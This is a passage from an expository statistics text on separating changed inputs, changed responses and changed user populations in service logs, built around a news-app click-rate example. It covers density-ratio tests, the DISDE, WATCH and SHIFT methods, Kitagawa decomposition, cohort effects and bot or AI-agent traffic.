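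Wide bins can make covariate shift look like concept drift. Suppose readers click 40% of the time at 7 p.m. and 20% at 11 p.m. in both months, but in June they open the app later in the evening. An "evening" bin would show a falling click rate without any concept drift. Narrower bins reduce this error but leave fewer records to compare in each. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, report that earlier work chose about n^(2/5) bins for n records, which for a million records means about 250 bins of 4,000. They show that, under a smoothness assumption, even bins of two records reduce power only by a limited amount.

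Another option is to estimate the density ratio r(x), an input's frequency in January divided by its frequency in June. If P(Y|X) has not changed, multiplying June's joint distribution by r(x) gives January's exactly. For example, if the desktop share falls from 50% to 25%, each June desktop record gets a weight of 2 and each phone record a weight of two thirds. If the click rates on each device are unchanged, the reweighted June data give January's overall click rate of 40%. If the reweighted rate is 33% instead, responses have changed.

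Lee and colleagues turn this into a test by training a classifier to tell January's records from the reweighted June ones. Without concept drift, its weighted accuracy should be no better than chance. The ratio has to be accurate, and they warn that irregular or very large ratios can make the test unstable. Practical methods for separating changed inputs from changed responses, such as DISDE, WATCH and SHIFT, also require assumptions.

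Sutherland examined whether a weaker guarantee about false alarms would help. The theorem concerns tests that, at a given sample size, keep the false alarm rate below α in every world without concept drift. A pointwise guarantee requires only that the rate in each such world eventually settle at α or below, which may take far longer in some worlds than in others. Many familiar tests, including the t-test for a mean, provide only this pointwise guarantee.

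Even then, no test can reliably detect every change as data accumulate, because any test has long-run power barely above α against some changes. But a test no longer has to be useless against every change. Sutherland constructs one with long-run power above α against all alternatives and close to 100% against any dependence above a chosen threshold. With α at 5%, a dependence half as strong as the threshold would trigger the alarm 52.5% of the time. Lowering the threshold as data accumulate would eventually catch every change, but in some cases without concept drift the false alarm rate would then keep returning to nearly 100%. An engineer with a finite log also can't know whether the guaranteed long-run false alarm rate applies yet.

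### Overlap

All of these comparisons require overlap, meaning inputs that occur in both periods. If the news app launches on televisions in March, it has no January click rate for television readers, and no amount of June data can show whether their responses changed. Lee and colleagues assume that the same inputs are possible in both samples. When Garg and colleagues use old responses to predict accuracy under covariate shift, they require the new inputs to lie within the range of the old ones.

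Reweighting is also unreliable when the two periods overlap only slightly. Suppose desktop falls from 50% of showings to 1%, and the app has 1,000 showings in June. The ten desktop showings each get a weight of 50, so they make up half of the reweighted total. One extra click among them raises the estimated click rate by five percentage points.

Recording the input in more detail makes overlap harder to achieve. If the input identifies the article, a newspaper may have almost no overlap between January and June, because few stories run in both months. An analyst can describe articles by length and topic instead, but this ignores any other differences between January's stories and June's.

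### Hidden context

Leaving detail out has its own cost, because it creates hidden context. Take the version of June where only the mix changes and delete the device column, so that the recorded input is simply "a long article". The click rate for that input is an average over the missing devices:

January: 0.50 × 60% + 0.50 × 20% = 40%

June: 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

Without the device column, the same event counts as concept drift instead of covariate shift, although nobody's behaviour on either device has changed. The missing column can also hide a real change in preferences, if a shift towards desktop offsets a fall in the per-device click rates.

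*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) analyses hidden context that affects both the input and the response. In its medical example, sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If patients become sicker on average, the link between treatment and recovery in the data can change even though the treatment works as well as before at each level of severity. If nobody recorded severity, observational data alone cannot show that the treatment's effect is unchanged.

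Randomising the input does not remove the problem. The news app could show long articles to randomly chosen readers in both months, and the click rate would still fall from 40% to 30% as the audience moved to phones. Recording the context does help. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) proposes detectors that flag only changes that a recorded context variable does not explain. With the device as context, such a detector should not flag a change when only the mix of devices shifts, but it cannot account for context that was not recorded.

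### What unlimited data would leave undecided

With unlimited records and full overlap, an analyst would know P(X) and P(Y|X) in both months exactly, and the limits of testing would no longer matter. Suppose she finds that the desktop share stayed at one half while click rates fell from 60% to 45% on desktop and from 20% to 15% on phones. At least three histories fit perfectly:

- Readers have lost some of their taste for long articles and click on them three quarters as often as before.
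- No reader has changed, but fewer of the showings on each device go to subscribers, who click more often.
- Readers click as often as ever, but the app now fails to record one click in four.

More records of the same kind cannot distinguish between these histories, because all three would produce the same figures for every device. Attaching a user number and subscription status to each record would show whether the same readers are clicking less. An independent count of opened pages would reveal any clicks missing from the records. If tastes did change, finding out whether the app changed them would require comparing these readers with similar ones the app had treated differently.

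## Methods that separate changed inputs from changed responses

An analyst has to establish whether responses changed, and by how much, before looking for the cause. If the inputs differ only in which of two devices was used, she can compare each device's click rates by hand. But a real log may record dozens of features of each occasion, and few combinations of them occur often enough to compare individually. The usual solution is to train a model to estimate how the inputs changed, then adjust for that change.

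### Estimating the density ratio with a classifier

Estimating an input's frequency in January and in June separately is difficult when inputs have many features. A classifier can estimate the density ratio r(x), the first frequency divided by the second, directly:

1. Pool equal numbers of January and June records, leaving out the responses.
2. Train the classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that a record with input x came from January.
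3. Calculate r(x) = π(x) / (1 − π(x)).

If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in January and June, and the pool has equal numbers of records from each month, then π(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)) and step 3 gives p(x) / q(x). If the numbers differ, the analyst multiplies the result of step 3 by the number of June records divided by the number of January records.

In the version of the news app example where both the mix and the rates change, the desktop share falls from 50% to 40%. An accurate classifier gives a desktop record a probability of 5/9 of coming from January, so its weight is 1.25. A phone record has a probability of 5/11 and a weight of 5/6. With these weights, June's click rates of 48% on desktop and 18% on phones give an overall rate of 33%, seven points below January's.

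The method needs accurate probabilities, which are harder to get than correct guesses. Lee and colleagues tried it on records of superconducting materials with 81 features. When they estimated the ratio with a simple linear classifier, several tests raised false alarms more often than the intended 5%. A more flexible classifier reduced the false alarms considerably. However, with 2,000 records, it increased the running time of the fastest test from 0.13 seconds to about 11 seconds.

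### Two routes to a test

The seven-point gap could be due to chance, so the analyst needs a test. The analyst can treat the month as a third variable, Z. If P(Y|X) is the same in both months, knowing the month does not help predict the response once the input is known. Statisticians call this conditional independence and have many tests for it.

The generalised covariance measure is one of the simpler tests. For each record, the analyst separately predicts the response and the month from the input alone, then multiplies the two prediction errors. Without concept drift, the average of these products should be close to zero. In the news app, the pooled click rate on desktop is about 55%. Desktop readers click more often than that in January and less often in June, so the errors are correlated and the average moves away from zero.

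Such tests usually assume that the number of records from each month is random, but an analyst typically has a fixed number from each. Lee and colleagues handle this by drawing the number of January records at random, adding June records until the total is slightly below the number available, and discarding the rest. With 2,000 records per month, this keeps 3,785 of the 4,000. In one simulation, a fast test called RCIT raised false alarms in 50% of runs without this step and in 4.8% with it. But for another test, WGSC, the step increased false alarms from 3.8% to 28.2% when random forests made the predictions.

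The other method applies an ordinary two-sample test to January's records and the reweighted June records. The analyst should estimate the ratio and run the test on separate parts of the data, because errors in the ratio could otherwise bias the result. In their simulations, Lee and colleagues used 80% of the data to estimate the ratio and 20% for the test.

The better approach depends on how far the inputs moved. In one simulation, Lee and colleagues shifted every response by the same amount and used a sample size of 2,000. When they confined the inputs to a narrow range, so that the density ratio could not become very large, the best density-ratio test detected the change in every run, and the generalised covariance measure detected it in 93% of runs. Without that limit, the density-ratio test detected the change in 9.4% of runs and the generalised covariance measure detected it in 70.2%.

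The generalised covariance measure has a different weakness: it is based only on average responses. When the change was mainly in how widely responses varied, it raised an alarm in about 4% of runs, no more than if nothing had changed. A related test, the projected covariance measure, detected that change every time. The generalised covariance measure can also miss a change in preferences when a rise in clicks on desktop offsets a fall on phones.

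### DISDE: dividing a change into three terms

A test shows whether responses changed but not how much of the ten-point fall is due to that change. Cai and colleagues designed DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) to estimate that share for a fall in a model's accuracy. The same calculation works for a click rate.

Dividing the fall requires a mix of inputs on which to compare the two months, and using January's or June's gives different answers. DISDE uses a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both months:

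s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The symbol ∝ means that the analyst rescales the results to add up to one. For desktop, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.222, and for phones 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.1 = 0.273. After rescaling, desktop makes up 44.9% of the shared distribution. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Calculate the average outcome in each month.
2. Train a classifier to tell January's inputs from June's.
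3. Weight each January record by the probability that its input came from June, and each June record by the probability that its input came from January. Both sets of records then follow the shared distribution.
4. Calculate the two weighted averages and take the differences between successive results.

| Mix of inputs | Click rates | Desktop share | Overall click rate | Change from the row above |
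|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | 50% | 40.0% | |
| Shared | January | 44.9% | 38.0% | −2.0 (inputs) |
| Shared | June | 44.9% | 31.5% | −6.5 (responses) |
| June | June | 40% | 30.0% | −1.5 (inputs) |

The three terms add up to the ten-point fall. Changed responses account for 6.5 points, which is between the six and seven points found using June's and January's mixes. Demographers use Kitagawa's decomposition to divide changes in rates in a similar way.

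The weights in step 3 are probabilities, so they cannot exceed one. This avoids the huge weights that make ordinary reweighting unstable when the two periods barely overlap, but it changes which inputs the result describes. If desktop falls from 50% of showings to 1%, it makes up only 3% of the shared distribution, so the response term describes phone readers almost exclusively.

In Cai and colleagues' employment example, the model trained without information on education was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. DISDE attributed 0.8 points of the drop to people who were common in both states but harder to predict, 6.3 points to changed responses and 1.4 points to people who were rarer in West Virginia. (The terms add up to about 8.4 points rather than nine because the two accuracies are rounded.) The response term had a standard error of about one point, so it is unlikely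 to be due to chance. DISDE correctly put most of the drop in the response term, but an analyst who did not know that education was missing could have concluded that similar people behave differently in the two states.

The division between the two input terms is less informative, and Cai and colleagues describe it as somewhat arbitrary. In principle, a large first term is a reason to reweight old records, and a large third term is a reason to collect new ones. But for the model trained on too many people aged 25 or under, reweighting worked well even though the first term was 2.0 points and the third was 5.2.

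The size of the response term also depends on how the analyst describes the inputs. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues compared two models that classify land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. They used each model's internal summary of an image as the input. For a standard model, DISDE attributed about 7.4 points of lost accuracy to inputs and almost none to responses. The second model's summaries made old and new images hard to tell apart. It lost nearly as much accuracy, but DISDE attributed 1.7 points to inputs and 5.3 to responses. A news app that uses a model to summarise its articles could also get a different split between inputs and responses if it changed the model.

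### WATCH: monitoring as the data arrive

DISDE compares two fixed periods, but a service's operators may want to detect a change within hours. If they run an ordinary 5% test on fresh data every day, they should expect a false alarm about every twenty days even if nothing changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

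The monitor gives each new record a score for how unusual it is, such as the gap between the predicted and the actual response. It then calculates a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of records with a score at least as high. If a new record has the third-highest score out of 100, its p-value is a random number between 0.02 and 0.03. When nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

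The monitor then bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each record, can bet that the next p-value will be low, bet that it will be high, or not bet. A bet on a low value multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 turns one unit into 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 turns it into 0.6. If nothing has changed, these bets break even on average, whatever the strategy. This makes the amount of money a martingale, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches c times the starting amount is at most 1/c. An alarm set at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off if nothing has changed. Fourteen consecutive p-values of 0.1 would trigger it if the monitor bet on low values each time.

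A plain monitor of this kind would also raise an alarm when only the inputs changed. WATCH avoids many of these alarms by weighting the old scores with an estimated density ratio. A second monitor, which uses only inputs, determines when the weighting starts. Together, the two monitors produce a diagnosis:

| Main monitor | Input monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Change detected | Mild change in inputs, already adjusted for |
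| Alarm | No change detected | Responses changed |
| Alarm | Change detected | Inputs changed too much to adjust for |

Prinster and colleagues altered the responses in three datasets to test how fast the main monitor detects such a change. They compared it with Podkopaev and Ramdas's 2021 sequential test, which tracks how often responses fall outside the model's predicted range. Both methods had a false alarm limit of 1%. The table gives the average number of observations between the change and the alarm.

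| Dataset | WATCH | Betting without weights | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending (MEPS) | 115.8 | 114.8 | 536.6 |
| Bicycle sharing | 190.0 | 192.4 | 602.5 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 169.7 | 802.9 |

WATCH needed less than a third as many observations as the older test to detect a change. The version without weights was just as fast, so the speed comes from betting on p-values. The weights mainly prevent unnecessary alarms. When the medical data shifted towards younger and more educated patients, the unweighted version raised an alarm but WATCH did not. WATCH's speed advantage was smaller when the methods only had to keep false alarms far apart on average. Under that requirement, it needed 102.1 observations on the medical data, compared with 111.3 for a different method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, and the two were practically equal on the bicycle data.

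The first four versions of the WATCH paper stated incorrectly that the p-values are independent of each other for any type of data, provided that the weights are right. Prinster and colleagues found the error after using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. In their counterexample with three observations, the second p-value helps to predict the third. A bettor who exploits this gains 8.3% on average from the third bet even though the null hypothesis is true, so the 1/c limit fails. The corrected theorem requires that the next observation not depend on the order of the earlier values, though it may depend on the values themselves.

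Independent records meet this condition, so the correction does not affect the published experiments. A recommender's records may not meet it. For example, a reader who has just finished two long articles may be less likely to open a third. The order matters even more if the recommender reacts to recent clicks.

A smaller problem is that the practical version compares every new record with the same old ones, which makes the p-values slightly dependent on each other. The 1/c limit is exact only if the monitor compares each new record with old records it hasn't used before, or has so many old records that their scores match the true distribution.

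### When inputs and responses change together

WATCH's diagnosis rule does not cover simultaneous changes in inputs and responses. Suppose the news app's readers start opening it later in the evening, at hours that were already common in January, and also spend one minute on a long article instead of four. The main monitor raises an alarm because of the shorter reading times, and the input monitor detects the later hours. Under the rule, the diagnosis is that the inputs changed too much to adjust for, although the app has plenty of January records from those hours and the important change is in the responses. Prinster and colleagues report no experiment in which both changed.

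A poor classifier can also cause both alarms. In one simulation where only the inputs changed, the main monitor raised an alarm when a simple classifier estimated the density ratio but not when a neural network did. An analyst who gets both alarms should therefore treat the cause as undecided and run DISDE or a conditional test on the records from before and after the suspected change.

In the mixed version of the news app, the main monitor might not raise an alarm if it scores each record by the gap between January's predicted click probability and the actual response. As clicks become rarer, the predictions get worse on desktop, where users usually clicked, and better on phones, where they usually didn't. With accurate weights, the average p-value in June would be 0.499, compared with 0.5 if responses had not changed. Betting on low p-values would therefore produce almost no evidence of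 a change, even though changed responses account for most of the fall in clicks. A score based on the click itself would react more strongly.

An earlier method, from *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020), can measure two kinds of change at once by running one betting process on the labels and another on the inputs that go with each label. Multiplying their winnings gives the total evidence against the assumption that nothing changed. On 9,298 images of handwritten digits, the label process multiplied its money by more than 10¹⁸ and the input process by about 10¹⁰, so both kinds of change were present. But Vovk defines concept shift as a change in P(X|Y), so in the news app a change in only the mix of devices would count as concept shift.

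### SHIFT: finding the people and variables behind a drop

An average can hide changes that cancel out. If showings are split evenly between desktop and phones in both months, and the click rate falls from 60% to 50% on desktop and rises from 20% to 30% on phones, DISDE's response term is zero. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-stage method called SHIFT to look for such differences between groups.

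The analyst first chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss of accuracy that matter, for example 5% of people and five percentage points. SHIFT's first stage then runs two separate tests for subgroups of at least that size, one for a larger loss caused by changed inputs and one for a larger loss caused by changed responses. It uses one part of the data to find a subgroup that may have lost accuracy and another part to test it. If it used the same records for both, a subgroup that had done badly only by chance could pass the test.

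If the first stage finds a loss, the second tests whether a change involving only one variable, or a small set of variables, could explain it. SHIFT flags a variable when the data do not rule that explanation out. A flag therefore suggests what to investigate, and may appear only because the dataset is too small to rule out many explanations.

In a simulation where responses changed in only one subgroup, SHIFT detected the change in 56% of runs. Two established tests based on kernels, which measure how similar records are, detected it in 26% and 6%. When the inputs changed instead, SHIFT detected the change in 94% of runs, and the kernel tests detected it in 0% and 46%.

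Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to a model that predicts who has public health insurance. The model was trained on census data from Nebraska, and its accuracy was 13.7 points lower in Louisiana. SHIFT found a subgroup, about half of the Louisiana data, in which accuracy fell by 19.4 points, and flagged demographic variables as a possible explanation. Updating the model only for that subgroup and those variables gave a score of 74.8, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect ranking. Retraining it for everyone gave 73.0, and the original model scored 69.2. The confidence intervals for the two updated models' scores overlap, so it is uncertain whether the targeted update is better.

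In the other case, a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital lost 6.1 points of accuracy when the researchers moved it from an academic hospital to one that serves mainly disadvantaged patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits as the leading explanation for both changed inputs and changed responses. The researchers then checked the data preparation and found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected this difference, the test for changed inputs was no longer significant.

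A similar fault in the news app could look like a change in readers' behavior. If an update made the app record tablets as desktop computers, both the desktop share and the desktop click rate could change even if readers behaved as before. SHIFT could point to the device variable, but someone would have to inspect the logging code to find the fault.

### Using these methods on a service's records

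None of the studies that introduced these methods tested them on recommender or chat records. The closest test applied SHIFT to online comments, where its first stage detected drops in the accuracy of a model that identifies toxic language. Prinster and colleagues name large general-purpose models and AI agents as targets for future work. Lee and colleagues (2026) compared twelve tests on simulations and on data about diamonds and superconductors, and no test performed best in every case.

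The conditional tests assume independent records, but in service records one enthusiastic reader may contribute hundreds of clicks. If that reader goes on holiday in June, the absence may look like strong evidence of a general change in a test that counts each click separately. An analyst can reduce this problem by drawing one record per reader and using different readers for January and June. This discards a lot of data, and it does not remove the influence of a recommender that learns from some readers' clicks and changes what others see.

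If a suitable test is still positive after these precautions, the analyst can conclude that responses to the same recorded inputs changed, at least for inputs that occur in both months. The cause remains unknown, because the 6.5 points in the news app could reflect a change in readers' tastes or in who the readers are.

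## Changes in who is using the system

Population change is a change in who uses a service or how much each person uses it. Changes in activity are easy to overlook because a click rate averages over showings rather than people. A reader who starts opening the news app twice as often counts twice as much towards the average, even if she clicks on the same share of what she sees.

### Averages that move when people do not

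Suppose the news app's two click rates belong to two kinds of reader instead of two devices. Enthusiasts click on 60% of the long articles they see and casual readers on 20%. The overall rate again falls from 40% to 30% if the enthusiasts' share of showings drops from half to a quarter. This would happen if new arrivals tripled the casual readers' showings, if two thirds of the enthusiasts left, or if every enthusiast opened the app a third as often. In all three cases, each reader responds to a long article as before.

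The average click rate can also stay the same when every reader changes. For example, each reader might become five percentage points more likely to click while the enthusiasts' share of showings falls to 37.5%.

Demographers face the same problem with birth and death rates. In *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, Vaupel and Canudas-Romo divide the change in a population average into change in the characteristic itself (direct) and change in the makeup of the population (compositional). Over a short period, the compositional part equals the covariance across groups between each group's average and its growth rate. An influx of new users therefore does not change the average click rate if they click as often as everyone else.

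### Kitagawa's decomposition

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide a change between two periods in 1955. It applies to the version of the news app where both the mix and the rates change, again with readers in place of devices:

| | January share of showings | June share of showings | January click rate | June click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 50% | 40% | 60% | 48% |
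| Casual readers | 50% | 60% | 20% | 18% |

For the composition effect, the analyst multiplies each group's change in share by the average of its two click rates, then adds up the results. For the rate effect, she multiplies each group's change in click rate by the average of its two shares:

Composition: (−0.10 × 54) + (0.10 × 19) = −3.5 points

Rates: (−12 × 0.45) + (−2 × 0.55) = −6.5 points

The two effects add up to the ten-point fall. Using averages means neither January nor June has to be the standard. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of such methods, describes this symmetry as the distinguishing feature of Kitagawa's approach.

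Some analysts prefer to keep the interaction as a separate third term. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which studies job postings, mainly uses this version and gives Kitagawa's symmetric version as an alternative. In the news app, the three-term version attributes −4 points to composition and −7 to rates, both measured from January, and +1 to the interaction. The interaction is positive because the enthusiasts, whose click rate fell most, also made up less of the audience by June. The symmetric version splits that point equally between the other two terms.

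Dividing the change further among many user characteristics is riskier. In *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) discuss a health official who wants to know whether one hospital has fewer deaths because it treats healthier patients or because it provides better care. They show that two popular techniques for breaking down a model's predictions can make the quality of care appear to differ when it doesn't.

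The same fault can occur in the news app. Suppose that in both January and June, a reader's expected weekly clicks equal her interest in politics plus her interest in sport, and that new arrivals raise the average interest in politics from 0 to 2. Functional ANOVA, one of the techniques, measures each interest relative to the current month's average, so the response to political interest appears to fall by 2 and the baseline appears to rise by 2, although neither changed. The two errors cancel, so the total for changed responses is still correct, but the breakdown by characteristic is wrong. Quintero and colleagues also note that the results depend on the order in which the analyst swaps one population's characteristics for the other's.

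### Why the analyst has to follow individuals

Kitagawa's formula contains only shares and rates, so it works equally well for devices and people. It also doesn't account for whether a group's members are the same individuals in both months, so the 6.5 points it attributes to rates could still come from new enthusiasts who were never as keen as January's.

The formula can also attribute a change in taste to composition. Suppose a fifth of the enthusiasts lose interest in long articles and start behaving like casual readers. The enthusiasts' share falls from 50% to 40%, each group's click rate stays the same, and the overall rate falls to 36%. Kitagawa's method attributes the entire four-point decline to composition, although it was caused by readers whose tastes changed.

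To avoid this, an analyst can group readers by a trait that later changes in taste cannot affect, such as the month they joined. Grouping them by how often they clicked in January is less reliable, because some of January's frequent clickers were having an unusual month, and their click rate will tend to fall by June even if their tastes are stable.

A panel, which follows the same individuals over time, allows a more direct comparison. The app's ten-point fall might look like this:

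| Readers | January share of showings | January click rate | June share of showings | June click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 75% | 36% | 60% | 34% |
| Left before June | 25% | 52% | | |
| Arrived after January | | | 40% | 24% |
| All | 100% | 40% | 100% | 30% |

Users who stayed account for two points of the fall. Departures account for four, because leavers received a quarter of January's showings and their click rate was 16 points above the stayers' rate (0.25 × 16 = 4). Arrivals account for the remaining four, because they received 40% of June's showings and their click rate was ten points below the stayers' rate (0.4 × 10 = 4).

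Even the two-point drop among the stayers may come from changes in how often they use the app. If those with the highest click rates opened it less often, the group's click rate would fall even if no individual's rate changed. The analyst can check this by treating each reader as a separate group in Kitagawa's formula, provided each has enough showings to estimate a rate.

### The people who leave

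Panels lose members, and those who leave usually differ from those who stay. Suppose half of January's readers lose their taste for long articles and delete the app, while the other half keep reading as before. A panel of the remaining readers shows no change. The change in taste shows up only as readers leaving, which a price rise or a better rival could also have caused.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a chatbot service that many people use for companionship. Those who used it more intensively at the first survey were more likely to still be using it at the second. A study of the service's logs over the same period would therefore have ended up with a sample tilted towards heavy users. The survey also reached 108 people who had stopped using the service and would be missing from a log, but people who ignored the second survey were still missing.

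An analyst who has only logs can give more weight to the remaining users who most resemble those who left. If 80% of heavy users and 40% of light users remain, each remaining heavy user counts as 1.25 people and each remaining light user as 2.5. This restores the original balance between heavy and light users. It corrects the estimate of how tastes changed only if the light users who left changed in the same way as those who stayed, which the analyst can't confirm from the logs.

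### Cohorts on Reddit

A cohort is a group of people who joined at about the same time. In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016) grouped Reddit users into cohorts by the year of their first post. Their data contained 1.17 billion comments and 114 million submissions from October 2007 to December 2014.

Between 2008 and 2014, the average Reddit comment became 14% shorter. Over the years to 2014, however, comments became 16% longer among users who had joined in 2008, 11% longer among the 2010 cohort and 3% longer among the 2012 cohort. The overall average fell because later cohorts wrote shorter comments and were much larger. An analyst who saw only that average might wrongly conclude that users had lost interest in long discussions. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when an analyst combines the groups.

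Barbosa and colleagues checked whether comment length rose within cohorts because people who wrote short comments had left. They divided each cohort by how long its members stayed. Comments became longer in every group, and the people who wrote the longest comments tended to leave earlier, which would have lowered the cohort averages. This is fairly strong evidence that people who stayed came to write longer comments.

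The number of posts per user followed the opposite pattern. The average rose with time since joining because people who posted little left early, and those who stayed had posted more from the start. These users' own activity was flat or slightly declining, so the rising average does not show that people become more active as they settle in.

Neither result shows what anyone preferred. Longer comments might reflect a taste for discussion, greater knowledge of the site or changes in its rules and interface. The data also exclude people who read and vote without posting, and votes might better indicate what most users like.

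### Cohorts of chatbot users

Studies of chat assistants have found population change on a similar scale. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, analysed English-language conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most people would be new users. Their first sample contained about 1,000 conversations from each day, 175,061 in all. Their second contained all the conversations of 11,905 people, with roughly equal numbers at each level of activity.

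In the daily sample, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individuals changed much less. For example, their sentences became 6–10% longer over their time on the service, but changes in the population were about three times as large. Some trends even went in opposite directions, with messages per conversation rising in the population but falling among moderately active individuals.

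Hicke and Tomlinson attribute the difference to new arrivals. To test this, they examined people who used Copilot on only one to four days and so had little time to change. Within this group, those who first appeared later differed from earlier arrivals in the same direction as the overall trend. Developers could easily have mistaken that trend for existing users learning to want more ambitious help. Users' requests are also part of the recorded input, so in a log without user IDs these arrivals would appear as covariate shift.

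The study gives good evidence that habits were stable on average, but it could miss many changes in preference. If some people moved towards creative writing and others moved away from it, the average might not change. The researchers also sorted requests into only nine purposes and thirty subjects, so someone who switched from one kind of story to another would appear unchanged.

Anthropic (2026) compared newer and longer-standing users of its assistant Claude in a single week in February 2026. People who had joined at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was about three points between people doing the same kinds of task, and about four after further adjustments for the model, the country and the type of use. People may get better at using Claude with practice, but Anthropic acknowledges that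 early adopters may have been more skilled from the start and that people who had little success may have left. It could not observe people who had signed up a year earlier and stopped using Claude.

### Age, period and cohort

Following the same people for longer would remove some of this uncertainty, but not all of it. Three kinds of time are involved. On a digital service, "age" is the time since a user joined, "period" is the date of the response and "cohort" is the date of joining. They are linked by an identity:

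age = period − cohort

A user who joined in January and clicks in June has an account age of five months. Any two of join date, click date and account age determine the third, so no amount of data can separate their linear effects.

Suppose that everyone's click rate on long articles is 40% in January and falls by two points a month, and that people who join later have the same rate as everyone else at the time. Two explanations fit these data perfectly:

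- An outside cause, such as the growing popularity of podcasts, lowers everyone's click rate by two points each month.
- Readers lose two points for each month they spend on the app, and each month's newcomers arrive two points less keen than those of the month before.

A mixture also fits, in which age, period and cohort each lower the click rate by one point a month. In *Age period cohort analysis*, Bell (2020) calls the full set of such combinations the "line of solutions". If α, π and γ are the monthly effects of age, period and cohort, adding any number to both α and γ and subtracting it from π leaves every predicted click rate unchanged.

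A panel does not avoid the problem, though researchers sometimes assume it does. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) explains that following one cohort reveals only α + π. In the news app example this is −2, so the analyst learns that readers changed but not whether time on the app or outside events changed them. A snapshot like Anthropic's reveals α − γ, the effect of experience minus the effect of having joined later. In the example this is zero, so long-standing readers look the same as newcomers even if the app has dulled their interest.

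The problem matters when deciding whether the system changed users' preferences. If a recommender gradually shapes tastes, its influence should grow with a user's time on the service, whereas the effect of a cultural trend depends on the date. When both produce steady trends, click logs cannot separate them. These patterns are also only a rough guide to the cause, since a redesign of the recommender can affect everyone on the same day, and people can tire of a service over time without being influenced by it.

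The problem affects only straight-line trends. If click rates drop by five points in August for every cohort and then recover, the analyst can still attribute the dip to something that happened in August. Assumptions about the direction of an effect also help. If the analyst is confident that newcomers are not getting keener and that outside events are not making long articles more popular, the effect of time on the app must lie between zero and −2 points a month. Fosse and Winship recommend reporting such ranges and measuring the suspected causes directly. For the app, that could mean recording how many short articles it has shown each reader instead of relying on the joining date.

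Bell warns against statistical methods that appear to need no assumption. These methods produce a single answer only by relying on a hidden assumption, and the answer is wrong if that assumption is wrong.

### False feedback

Cohort analysis assumes that each account represents a person responding on their own behalf. False feedback violates this assumption. Bots click automatically, paid raters give the ratings they are paid for, and organised campaigns raise or lower an item's score regardless of whether the participants like it.

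In Kitagawa's terms, such accounts are another group with its own share and click rate. If one in seven of January's showings went to bots that always clicked, and people clicked 30% of the time, the overall rate would be 40%, and it would fall to 30% once the bots left. Ratings are even easier to distort because few people give them. Suppose an assistant's users rate 10,000 of its million answers in a day, and 80% of the ratings are positive. A campaign that adds 1,000 negative ratings, one for every thousand answers, lowers the positive share to 73%.

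Automated use can distort a dataset meant to show what people want. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, which researchers have used to train models and build benchmarks. Hicke and Tomlinson examined a version that runs to July 2025 and found huge spikes in its later months, caused by large numbers of prompts that followed identical templates for tasks such as translation. An analyst could have mistaken these spikes for growing public interest in translation. Hicke and Tomlinson discarded everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of this traffic.

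They also removed internet addresses with more than 161 conversations, or linked to more than three countries, states or languages. These were less than 0.2% of addresses but had about a fifth of all conversations, counting both those removed and those kept. This shows how much a few addresses can affect the totals. It is not an estimate of how much traffic was automated, because many of the addresses may have been shared networks with genuine users.

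AI-written answers are harder to spot, because a real person owns the account. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for three signs of AI help: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer rapid retries. These signs grew stronger from one joining cohort to the next, over a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. If a website's operators took the drop in retries as a sign that users now wanted harder problems, they could be responding to the abilities of the users' AI tools.

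The evidence is indirect, because Yao did not observe AI use and the shift did not coincide closely with either release. Among users with no record of taking part in two elite contests that ban AI, a stronger pattern after ChatGPT's release was associated with slower improvement. Among those who had taken part, the association was weaker and not statistically significant. Yao suggests that the elite group used AI to support their practice, while many others used it to replace practice. If so, people who are doing the work and people who are not can produce similar records.

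AI agents that act for people also make it harder to detect changes in preferences. Anthropic found that between November 2025 and February 2026, two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share of the requests that other software sends to Claude: sales outreach, including drafting cold emails, and trading and market monitoring. When an agent chooses an article or a product, the choice depends on both its owner's instructions and how the agent fills gaps in them. An update to the agent could therefore change thousands of recorded choices overnight, even if no owner's preferences had changed.

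Several signals help to distinguish false feedback from a real change of taste:

| Signal | More typical of false feedback | More typical of a change of taste |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Many accounts change within hours, or act at regular intervals | People change at different times |
| Content | Repeated wording or identical sequences of actions | Varied wording and behaviour |
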